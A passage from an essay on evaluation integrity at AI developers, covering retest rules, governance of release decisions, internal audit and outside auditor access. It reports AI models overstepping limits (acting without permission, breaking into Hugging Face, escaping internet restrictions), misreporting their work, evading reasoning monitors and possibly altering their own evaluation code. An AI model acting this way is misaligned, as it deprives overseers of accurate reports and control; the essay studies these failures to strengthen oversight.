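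| Equal treatment of good and bad results | Look for the same faults whatever the score, including faults that made the model look safer | Analysis plans that researchers finalise before they know which patients had which treatment |
| A retest size fixed beforehand | Set the number of runs or questions, and the rule for combining them, before the retest | Limits on drug retests; Kaur's preregistered detection rates |
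| Retention and disclosure of every run | Keep and report the original result, the retests and any trial runs | The drug rules on keeping data; Vaccaro's pilot history |
| A decision by someone without a stake in the release | Let a person who gains nothing from the launch accept or reject the revision | Kaur's independent evaluators |

The conditions protect against different abuses, so a developer can't make up for breaking one by meeting another. For example, a developer that proves a real fault may have searched only for faults whose correction would help it. And if it sets the number of retests in advance but hides the first result, readers won't know that the model was retested.

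The drug rules don't fully meet the last condition, because the quality unit that approves a batch of medicine belongs to the company that sells it.

### The argument and the objections to it

The case for these conditions rests on four claims:

1. A favourable result is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would have been less likely to get it.
2. If a developer chooses its method after seeing the result, unsafe models become more likely to get a favourable one.
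3. Outsiders can rely on a revision only if someone other than the developer can check what it decided, and when.
4. Until that check is complete, the developer should act on the less welcome result.

If all four are true, a developer should set aside an unfavourable result only under conditions like these. A revision that does not meet them may still be correct, but outsiders have little reason to trust it.

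The earlier example of a release rule that allows 5 failures in 100 prompts shows how much evidence a late choice can destroy. On a single run, a model that fails 4% of prompts is about 4.4 times as likely to pass as one that fails 8%. If the developer keeps the best of five runs, the better model is only 1.6 times as likely to pass, so a pass is weak evidence of which model it has. If the developer pools all five runs instead, the ratio is about 150.

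#### Fixed rules can preserve bad tests

If safe and unsafe models get the same score on a test, a rule that makes the test hard to abandon protects a useless result. This objection rests on the same idea as the conditions, that a result matters only if it separates safe models from unsafe ones. The conditions let a developer replace a bad test by showing what is wrong with it, dropping it for every model and publishing the old score beside the new one.

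Vaccaro accepts that preregistration may occasionally make researchers report an analysis they now consider inferior. But a developer can report that analysis without relying on it, and readers can then judge whether the replacement was an improvement or a way to avoid an unwelcome result.

#### Nobody can foresee every flaw

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of evaluating the most advanced models as "not fully mature". It cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems. No evaluator could have listed them all in a plan, and models will also find ways to cheat that nobody has thought of.

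Vaccaro, like Carro and colleagues, says that evaluators may depart from a plan if they disclose and explain the departure. A useful log would record when staff found the flaw, whether they already knew the score, and what the result would be with and without the change. Evaluators may also explore freely, as long as they don't present an unexpected result as one they had predicted.

This is still the hardest objection to answer, because a biased choice is still biased after the developer logs it. If the developer has to rewrite most of its plan, the original gives little protection, and the other conditions matter more, especially having someone without a stake decide whether the change was justified.

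#### Publishing the details may be unsafe

A detailed plan for a biological weapons test could help an attacker, and a published question may end up in a model's training data. STREAM therefore lets developers leave sensitive details out of a report if they show them to an independent third party, which publicly confirms that it has seen them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that national AI safety institutes keep confidential registers for studies of how much a model helps people do harm. Independent reviewers would check the methods before the study began, and only approved auditors could see the plan.

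Outsiders need to know that the plan came before the result. A confidential register can confirm that the plan was lodged before the result was reported, without revealing the test questions, but it can't show that the developer didn't run the test privately first. Vaccaro proposes that researchers declare they haven't begun collecting data, which makes lying riskier but doesn't prevent it. Carro and colleagues add that reviewers can ask for changes to the plan, after which a plan written to fit finished results would no longer fit them. A plan lodged before the final model exists is also harder to fake, although scores from earlier snapshots may give the developer a good idea of what to expect.

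The public would have to trust the institute, and the institute would need enough skilled staff to review plans quickly. Both are weaknesses, but having to trust a developer that profits from the release is a bigger one.

#### Delay is costly

A developer that waits for a retest may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and users go without a model that may turn out to be safe. Whether it should wait depends on how bad it would be to miss a real danger. Kaur turns this judgement into a standard of evidence:

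τ = 1 / (L × O)

L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay unnecessarily, and O is the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. The result must be at most τ times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. If the developer considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds, τ is 0.01. The table shows how many prompts a model would have to answer without a harmful response.

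| Harm rate of an unsafe model (a safe one has half this rate) | Missed danger 10 times as costly as delay | Missed danger 100 times as costly as delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 prompts | 915 prompts |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 prompts | 9,204 prompts |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 prompts | 92,097 prompts |

A developer that worries more about delay can therefore justify a smaller test, but it should still choose the size before seeing the result. For common harms, even the stricter standard requires fewer than 1,000 prompts, which an automated test can run quickly. For rare harms, the developer may need other evidence, such as results from skilled attackers who try to break the model.

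Vaccaro and colleagues also consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, and want studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. They acknowledge that large studies with human participants can take months while models advance from week to week, so they suggest using cheaper tests to predict the outcome for minor new versions. Human trials would be kept for spot checks and for models whose predicted risk exceeds a preset limit.

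A developer can sometimes act on the less welcome result without stopping a release, by adding stronger safeguards while it investigates, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The case for acting on that result is weaker for minor behaviour problems, where a long delay could hurt users more than the occasional bad answer.

### A biology test with leaked questions

Suppose a developer uses 200 biology questions to test whether a model can solve unfamiliar laboratory problems. A score of 60% or more triggers stronger safeguards, and the model scores 63%. Staff then find 30 of the questions, with their answers, on a public website that was in the training data.

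| Questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 126 | 63.0% |
| The 30 leaked questions | 27 | 90.0% |
| The other 170 | 99 | 58.2% |

In an arbitrary revision, the developer deletes the leaked questions, publishes 58.2% as the score and releases the model without the safeguards. The leak is real, and the model probably remembered some of the answers, so the developer has shown a cause for the revision. But its staff looked for leaks only because the score was too high, and they didn't look for errors that lowered it. They didn't retest the model. The system card leaves out the original 63%, and the manager in charge of the launch approved the change.

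The new score is also weak evidence, because a model with a true accuracy of 60% on such questions would get fewer than 102 of 170 right about 47% of the time by chance.

In a revision that meets the conditions, the developer has filed a plan with a national AI safety institute before the test. Under the plan, staff search for leaked questions and recheck the grading whatever the score. They find the same 30 leaked questions. Among the other 170, they find three correct answers that the grader had rejected and one wrong answer that it had accepted. The model now has 101 correct answers out of 170, or 59.4%, and one more correct answer would put it back at the threshold.

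The plan also requires 400 new questions, which the developer adds to the 170 sound ones. The developer can rule out the ability only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 60%, which here means at most 318 correct answers out of 570. A model with a true score of 60% would score that low only about 2% of the time. The developer keeps the stronger safeguards in place while biologists write the new questions.

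The model answers 212 of the new questions correctly, which brings its combined score to 313 out of 570, or 54.9%, with an interval of about 51% to 59%. A reviewer at the institute, who has no stake in the release, accepts the rule-out. The developer publishes the original score, both corrections and the retest. If the model had answered 230 of the new questions correctly, its combined score would have been 58.1%, still below 60%, but the interval would have reached 62% and the safeguards would have stayed.

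The developer can exclude the leaked questions from a test of unfamiliar problems, but it must separately assess whether the model's 27 correct answers to those questions would help someone build a weapon.

A developer without an earlier plan could still do much of this. It could file the retest plan before anyone writes the new questions, record that the search for leaks was unplanned, and check reassuring results for errors that made the model look less capable. The revision would be less convincing, because the developer would already have known which outcome it needed when it chose the size of the retest and the rule for combining the scores.

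## Who inside a developer may change a result

The hardest of these conditions for a company to meet is that someone without a stake in the release makes the decision, because nearly everyone there gains when a model goes on sale. How close a developer comes to meeting it depends on who can reopen, overrule or omit a result.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's biology team, cybersecurity team and newly formed Takeoff Intel team tested Claude Opus 4.6 for dangerous capabilities. They summarised their findings in a capabilities report, which the Alignment Stress Testing team independently reviewed and criticised. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive received both documents. Anthropic kept gathering evidence and consulted outside experts on the final results. Takeoff Intel then issued a final version of the report, and Alignment Stress Testing commented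 on it. The two executives then decided which safeguards the model needed.

Anthropic describes these roles but doesn't list the powers that come with them. The table shows what each role would allow.

| Step | Who acts | What they could do to a result |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The three testing teams | Rerun a test, exclude a transcript or change the grading |
| First report | The three testing teams | Leave a finding out or describe it more mildly |
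| Critique | Alignment Stress Testing | Challenge a finding, but not overrule it |
| Final report | Takeoff Intel | Revise a finding after new evidence or criticism |
| Decision | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Accept a finding, reject it or draw a different conclusion |
| System card | Anthropic, without naming a team | Omit a result, or amend it after publication |

The people at the start of this chain have the least authority but the most control over the evidence. If an engineer excludes a transcript as a broken run and doesn't mention the exclusion in the report, Alignment Stress Testing can question that decision only if it sees the raw records. In its account of the release decision, Anthropic doesn't say who has to approve a rerun or an exclusion.

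Two of Anthropic's practices limit this control. The company included every snapshot's scores in its assessment, so a team couldn't report only the snapshot with the most convenient scores. The Alignment Stress Testing team also commented on both versions of the report, so it could notice if a finding became milder between them.

The executives who receive results last would find it harder to alter a score that several teams have seen, but they decide what it means. They did this when they ruled out the AI research ability despite the benchmark scores. Information can also get lost before it reaches them, much as the staff survey's headline result, 0 of 16, leaves out the five first answers that were less reassuring.

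Anthropic had already given up some of this discretion. With Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was more capable, written to the standard that applies above the AI research threshold. It said it wanted to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" to comply with its policy. The executives therefore couldn't avoid the report by concluding that the model was below that threshold. But Anthropic published the report on 10 February 2026, shortly after the launch, so outside readers couldn't use it to question the release beforehand.

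On the same day, Anthropic changed the system card's description of this promise from "all future models" above Opus 4.5's level to "all future frontier models", explaining that the new wording matched the original commitment. The word "frontier" narrows the promise, but the changelog shows both versions, so readers can compare them with the earlier card.

### When the model helps to test itself

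In a short passage of the Opus 4.6 system card on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic disclosed that the model had helped to debug its own evaluations. It also warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Anthropic said it was monitoring this risk and developing countermeasures, which it didn't describe.

Anthropic was mainly concerned about a model with harmful aims. It found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6 and believed that its standard training was unlikely to produce them. Neither reason rules out an honest mistake. A well-behaved model can misunderstand how a grader should work and propose a fix that shifts the score, and a hurried engineer may approve it. The result would then change without anyone intending it, and the executives would receive the new score as an ordinary finding.

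OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi, describes how a model could deliberately alter evaluation code or results, or mislead researchers about experiments. Such work might look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but it could weaken the safety measures for later models if it got past automated checks and human review. OpenAI presents this as a possible threat and doesn't claim that it has happened.

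Both companies could reduce the risk by keeping a copy of the grading code that the model under test can't change. Staff could then grade the same transcripts with the old and new code, and investigate any difference before using the new score.

### Who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different parts of the company, reviews safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends the level and type of safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The group can also reopen a result. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it can recommend approving a release, or it can request more evaluation or stronger protection.

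At both companies, an internal group can object to a release, but executives make the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends a course of action, and Anthropic's stress testers criticise a report. Leaders who reject a recommendation have to overrule an identifiable group, which may make them more careful, although the public won't necessarily find out.

OpenAI has added more checks since July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model now needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, and it requires stronger evidence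 of good behaviour throughout training. A bad result can therefore stop a model before employees use it for practical work.

OpenAI is less clear about who conducts these reviews. It says that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, which now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. This could simply mean that routine reviews don't need senior attention, but it also leaves OpenAI free to decide which results the group sees, and the group can't make a recommendation based on a result it never sees.

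When OpenAI introduced the separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers legal requirements, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, which is an early warning of a dangerous capability. Google gives three examples of these bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Because these are only examples, readers can't tell which committee would decide in a particular case, or whether one could overrule another.

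This vagueness is common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability, meaning internal and external oversight, among the elements that developers' policies share. But when Stelling and colleagues examined 12 of these frameworks, they often couldn't tell who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer. The median score for risk governance was 20%, while a company that matched its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 75%, the largest gap in any of the four areas they assessed. They suggest that governance may be easier to improve than the science of measuring AI risk because other industries have already worked out how to govern risk.

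### GPT-4o, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Two decisions at OpenAI show how much the same company's response to an internal warning can vary.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and too ready to endorse users' anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published a week later, explains what went wrong. The standard evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, released the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April and admitted that the release had been a mistake.

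OpenAI gave its good scores more weight than its testers' unease, so nobody had to alter a score for the launch to go ahead. The testers could report their unease, but they couldn't make the company investigate it first. OpenAI then promised to let concerns of this kind block a release even when other measures looked good.

In September 2026, internal safety tests raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The model had also become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Mint presents this as a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it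 within its limits.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said a new model "didn't quite meet the bar" on authorisation and communication with users, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). She didn't explain how OpenAI decided to scrap the release, so it isn't clear whether the leadership followed a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group or acted on its own.

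The decision was commercially awkward. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that the news came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference and on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5. But OpenAI also had reasons to be unusually careful that month. It was dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due within days, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from releasing models without outside safety checks. The decision shows that OpenAI can act on a bad result when doing so is commercially awkward, but not that it would do so under less scrutiny.

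According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI also planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. That is a reasonable response to a failed behaviour test, provided OpenAI runs the same test on the next version.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so no system card gives its scores or identifies the tests it failed. The cards for the models before and after it offer some clues. In September, OpenAI used tests called Coding Deception and Broken Search Tool to check whether GPT-6 Astra deceived users. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card OpenAI published on 7 October, nine days after the news that GPT-6.1 had been misreporting its work, includes another test in its contents list, called Blocker Deception. So does the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale on 17 November. Blocker Deception may be a test that GPT-6.1 failed or one that OpenAI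 added in response, but the timing alone doesn't establish either.

The highlights of the GPT-6.2 card, as thezvi quotes them, compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra:

| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests | Similar |
| Leaving known obstacles out of reports on its work | More likely |
| Signs of evaluation awareness | More |
| Avoiding detection by monitors that read its reasoning | Better in some tests |

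The second row concerns the same kind of fault that helped keep GPT-6.1 off the market. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, and leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misstating what the model did. But OpenAI may equally have accepted in November a level of misreporting that it had rejected in September. Readers could tell these possibilities apart if OpenAI published GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests and the standard that both models had to meet.

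The last two rows make the first one less reassuring. A model that recognises more tests and is better at getting past the monitors may behave worse in ordinary use than its scores suggest. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. This may be too pessimistic, since neither finding shows that the model behaved well only because it was being tested. OpenAI deserves credit for putting the unwelcome comparisons in its highlights, where most readers will see them.

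Mowshowitz also reports that on launch day OpenAI edited a passage about AI self-improvement. In his paraphrase, it changed from "this is coming" to "this might someday happen". He thought the difference was slight, and the edit didn't affect the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High threshold. But someone at OpenAI could still soften a published statement about risk after the internal decision, when the Safety Advisory Group's work on the release was presumably over. A developer can guard against this by having the group that reviewed the original wording approve later changes.

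### The case for internal audit

Most large companies in other industries have internal auditors, who check whether the company's controls work. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should have them too. He uses a common model of risk management with three lines. The first line is the managers and staff who run the business. The second is the specialists who advise them on risk and challenge their decisions. The third is internal audit, which assesses the work of the other two and reports directly to the board.

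In the decision on Opus 4.6, the testing teams resemble the first line and Alignment Stress Testing resembles the second. Neither acts as an auditor, because both send their findings to the executives who decide on the release. The same is true of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. An auditor would check whether the company had followed its own rules, for example by comparing the runs in the system card with all the runs that staff had started, and would report its findings to the board. It wouldn't repeat the evaluations or decide whether a model was safe.

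Auditors should be separate from the evaluation team because the team can't easily audit itself. A team that has spent weeks fixing a test will tend to believe its fixes were right, and may not notice that it looked for faults only in unwelcome results. An auditor who took no part in that work can ask whether the team checked the welcome results too.

An audit can find unjustified exclusions by checking only a sample. Suppose staff excluded 200 transcripts from an evaluation, six of them without a good reason. An auditor who re-examines 40 exclusions chosen at random has about a 74% chance of finding at least one of the six. Re-examining 80 raises the chance to about 96%. One unjustified exclusion wouldn't prove bad faith, but it would be a reason to check the rest.

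Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can gain influence over it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. The last condition may be very hard to meet in AI. Accountants can learn to recognise a suspicious transaction from long experience, but few people can recognise a suspicious change to an AI grader, and developers want to hire those people to build evaluations.

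Few developers have publicly committed to internal audit. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the 12 companies 0% for it. Some of the seven may have auditors they don't mention in their frameworks, but outsiders can't rely on a check that a company hasn't described.

### Logs, access rights and reporting channels

Auditors can't check a run they don't know about, so a useful log would automatically record every run when it starts, including those that staff stop early, with the model snapshot, the settings and the version of the grading code. It would also record when each person first saw the score. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell whether staff already knew how an exclusion would affect the result when they decided on it.

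A log is trustworthy only if the people with a stake in a result can't edit it. Staff who run an evaluation need to add records but not delete them. The manager responsible for a launch needs to see the results but doesn't need to change the grading code. Since models now do much of the work on evaluation software, the same limits should apply to them. A developer could also require a named employee to approve each change a model proposes to an evaluation and to explain in writing what the change does.

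Someone with enough authority also has to act on what the records show. On 20 September 2026, according to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert 15 minutes after a model in training got around its internet restrictions, but the company did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. The incident did not involve a disputed test result, but it shows the same gap between detecting a problem and deciding what to do about it.

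Logs also don't record pressure to change a result. If a manager suggests in conversation that a team should look at a bad score again, the log will show only a properly recorded rerun. An employee who was present may be the only source of evidence. For this reason, Schuett suggests that internal auditors could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic allowed staff to report possible violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised to protect them from retaliation and to create a route to the board for complaints about the officer. That route is essential because the officer makes the final decision with the chief executive, and an employee may want to question the officer's judgement. Complaints about the chief executive need a similar route for the same reason.

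A reporting channel works only if staff know what happened to the results. A biologist who ran one test may never learn that the final report left it out. If the developer shows each team the final report before the decision, the team can check whether it is complete. This would take little effort, although the company might have to restrict the most sensitive details. Staff who report a problem and get no answer may need to go outside the company, and legal protection then becomes important.

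### When everyone answers to the same leadership

The obvious objection to these arrangements is that the testers, their critics and the advisory groups all work for the executives who want to release the model. Those executives can control promotions and budgets, and can usually reject advice they dislike. An internal critic may therefore learn to raise only objections that leadership is likely to accept.

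Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have expressed doubts about their leaders. In November 2026, the news outlet Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, the sources described unreleased models that concealed their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and tests in which the models were difficult or at times impossible to control. Employees feared that their leaders would put profit ahead of safety. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful* reports that some felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

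In replies to Axios, OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic also said that it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

The report is reason to take the objection seriously, but it doesn't show that executives interfered with an evaluation. The sources were anonymous, and their concerns, as these outlets describe them, were about how companies train, control and release models. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The number of people who spoke to a journalist suggests that internal discussion hadn't resolved their concerns, but it doesn't show whether they had tried a formal channel first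 or, if so, what response they got.

The companies' replies only partly answer the employees' concern. A delay or a new requirement shows that leaders sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the employees feared what leaders would do when the commercial stakes were higher, and leaders can also withdraw the requirements they have adopted.

Anthropic also said in its reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which matters for judging OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well, but sets an extremely high bar for those it releases. If the bar for internal use is lower, a model that fails the release tests can still write code, analyse data or help to evaluate its successor. The people who decide on internal use therefore need to see the same unfavourable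 results, even though there is no launch to delay.

Internal bodies still have advantages that are hard to replace. They can examine raw transcripts, unreleased snapshots and failed runs every day, and they can question a result before the company announces a launch date. They are well suited to catching honest mistakes and the small, selective choices that staff make without noticing. Leaders usually have no reason to protect such mistakes, and a chief executive who wants the truth benefits from hearing about them.

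Internal safeguards are much weaker when the chief executive has already decided what the answer should be. A board committee is the best one in that case, because a board can usually remove a chief executive. But its members may share the company's interest in a release, especially if they own shares, and they depend on what others tell them. A committee that receives only the final report will see only the evidence that management chose to include, so it needs auditors who can bring it the log of runs and staff objections without asking the chief executive first.

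## What outside auditors can see and publish

Outside auditors depend on a company's executives for access, though not for promotion. They can detect a discarded or altered result only if they see the right records, and they can tell the public about it only if their contract lets them.

### The records that would expose a change

Each way of changing a result leaves different evidence.

| Change | What an auditor would need to see |
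|---|---|
| Reporting only the best of several runs | A list of every run, including those that staff stopped early |
| Excluding transcripts | The original transcripts, with the date of each exclusion and the reason for it |
| Regrading answers | The old and new grading code, and the scores under each |
| Moving a threshold | Dated drafts of the threshold, and the date when staff first saw the score |
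| Revising an expert judgement | Each person's first answer, and a full record of any follow-up |
| Leaving a finding out of the final report | Earlier drafts, and the staff who ran the test |

Records often show what changed but not why, so the auditor also needs to question the people who made the change, preferably without their managers in the room. An engineer may have had a good reason for an exclusion and never written it down.

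If staff leave a run off the list that the developer compiles for the auditor, the auditor won't find it even by checking every entry. The auditor needs a second source to compare with the list, and records of computing use are a good candidate because every evaluation takes computer time. If the list shows five runs of a test and the computing records show eight jobs of that size, the auditor can ask what the other three were.

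Testing the model again can't replace these records. In the earlier example, the model fails 8% of prompts and the rule allows 5 failures in 100. If the developer reports one passing run, an auditor could try several thousand new prompts and confirm the 8% rate, but still not know how the developer got its pass. A single run would pass 18% of the time, and the best of five would pass 63% of the time. The reported pass is about 3.5 times as likely if the developer kept the best of five runs, which is a reason for suspicion but far from proof.

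### Testing a model, reviewing a report and auditing a process

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside evaluators have tested models through external interfaces before release. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, OpenAI gave it remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning and a setup guide for the software around it. METR could use this access to catch the model cheating, but not to learn how often OpenAI had run its own tests.

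An outsider can also review a developer's written argument, as METR did with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For that review, METR saw an internal critique of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research, and could draw on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. A reviewer with this material can find a weak inference or a sentence that doesn't match the evidence. But METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with survey respondents, and it didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the unpublished evidence out of its report.

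OpenAI used a similar review for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. It had trained the models further to estimate the worst that an attacker could do with them, and few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that training. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers could see where it disagreed with the assessors.

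Reviewers can sometimes work without a contract. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, assessed a published analysis of a training mistake and mostly agreed with it. The reviewer argued that AI companies should routinely let outsiders judge whether the companies have enough evidence for their claims about risk.

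In a process audit, the auditor also asks who ran each test, what they changed and whether they knew the score at the time. OpenAI's 2025 account of its outside assessments covers model tests, reviews of methods and probing by subject experts, but no process audits. But OpenAI defines "assessment" in its 2026 playbook broadly enough to include interviews and reviews of a company's processes. It also asks outside evaluators to report how many attempts and retries they allowed and how any confirmed faults affected the scoring. An auditor could ask a developer for the same details about its own tests.

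A process audit doesn't make the other kinds of work unnecessary, because a developer can keep perfect records of a badly designed test.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
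|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | The proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust and examine a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
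| AAL-4 | Rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A lower-level audit can still catch a run that staff forgot to report, because nobody is trying to hide it. Deliberate concealment is much harder to catch, and even an AAL-2 auditor may miss a run that executives removed from the records before handing them over. Anyone told that an auditor has approved a system card therefore needs to know the level of the audit.

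For the higher levels, auditors would need governance records, interviews with staff, and information about training and how computing power is allocated. Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. For example, approval of one version of a model shouldn't carry over to a later version that behaves differently.

To protect independence, they recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between an auditing firm and a developer. Standard terms would make it harder for a developer to choose an auditor for its leniency. The developer could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

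Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more business if developers adopted these proposals. That is a reason to compare them with practice in other industries, as Brundage and colleagues do. Financial auditors and product-testing laboratories already handle confidential information under controlled terms.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

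Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and have access similar to an employee's. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Sensitive material can stay in the building, and evaluators can discuss a surprising finding in person with someone who understands it.

METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues consider this a useful pilot, but want developers to go much further:

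- Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer should explain any refusal.
- They should work continuously, with additional investigations after serious incidents or major changes.
- They should publish detailed reports at least every quarter, including recommendations that the developer hasn't carried out.
- The developer should be able to redact only sensitive information, and the evaluator should tell readers whether the redactions matter to the conclusions.
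- A named senior employee should answer for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or a similar body.

Continuous access would be especially useful for detecting altered results. An evaluator who sees a score on the day it arrives doesn't have to reconstruct it months later from records that staff may have changed.

The minimum scope that Charnock and colleagues propose for assessments covers the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and model alignment. It does not cover how the company handles dangerous-capability scores before a release, so an evaluator could work inside a developer for a year without comparing a system card with the list of evaluation runs behind it. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to expand into other areas, and the handling of unfavourable results would be a sensible addition.

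### Who approves the published findings

Access is of little use to the public if the evaluator can't publish what it finds. A survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, listed several possible publishing arrangements. Under the most independent one, evaluators may publish without the company's approval once the model is released. Under another, the company reviews their findings, and may redact them, before they publish. A company can also promise in advance to print an independent report in its model card without redactions.

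In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators, which require them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit the grounds on which it can refuse approval.

The excerpts also treat an evaluator's results as confidential if they come from a model, or a snapshot of one, that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. A result from an abandoned model could therefore stay secret, even though a bad result may be why OpenAI abandoned the model. If an outside evaluator had tested GPT-6.1 Astra under these terms, it would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish its findings. OpenAI sometimes allows such publication. SecureBio, for example, reported the poor refusal rate of an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

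METR described the terms of its work on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its own publications. Reuters and CNA reported the terms of two assessments that METR and Redwood did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

| Assessment | The developer's control over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report | A general veto, as well as a right to redact | Anthropic redacted nothing |
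| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Review and approval by OpenAI's communications and legal staff | METR published all three of its estimates |
| METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Redaction of non-public information | METR told readers that, beyond what it had noted, no redaction was important to its conclusions |
| METR and Redwood's pilot of embedded assessment | Redactions that the evaluators could not independently disclose | OpenAI received 61 pages, and the public received a broad summary |

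#### Anthropic's veto

METR began its official review on 6 March 2026, a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April, and the original and updated reviews on 27 April. In an appendix, METR explained which criticisms it had removed from the updated version and why, so readers can see how Anthropic's planned changes affected the review.

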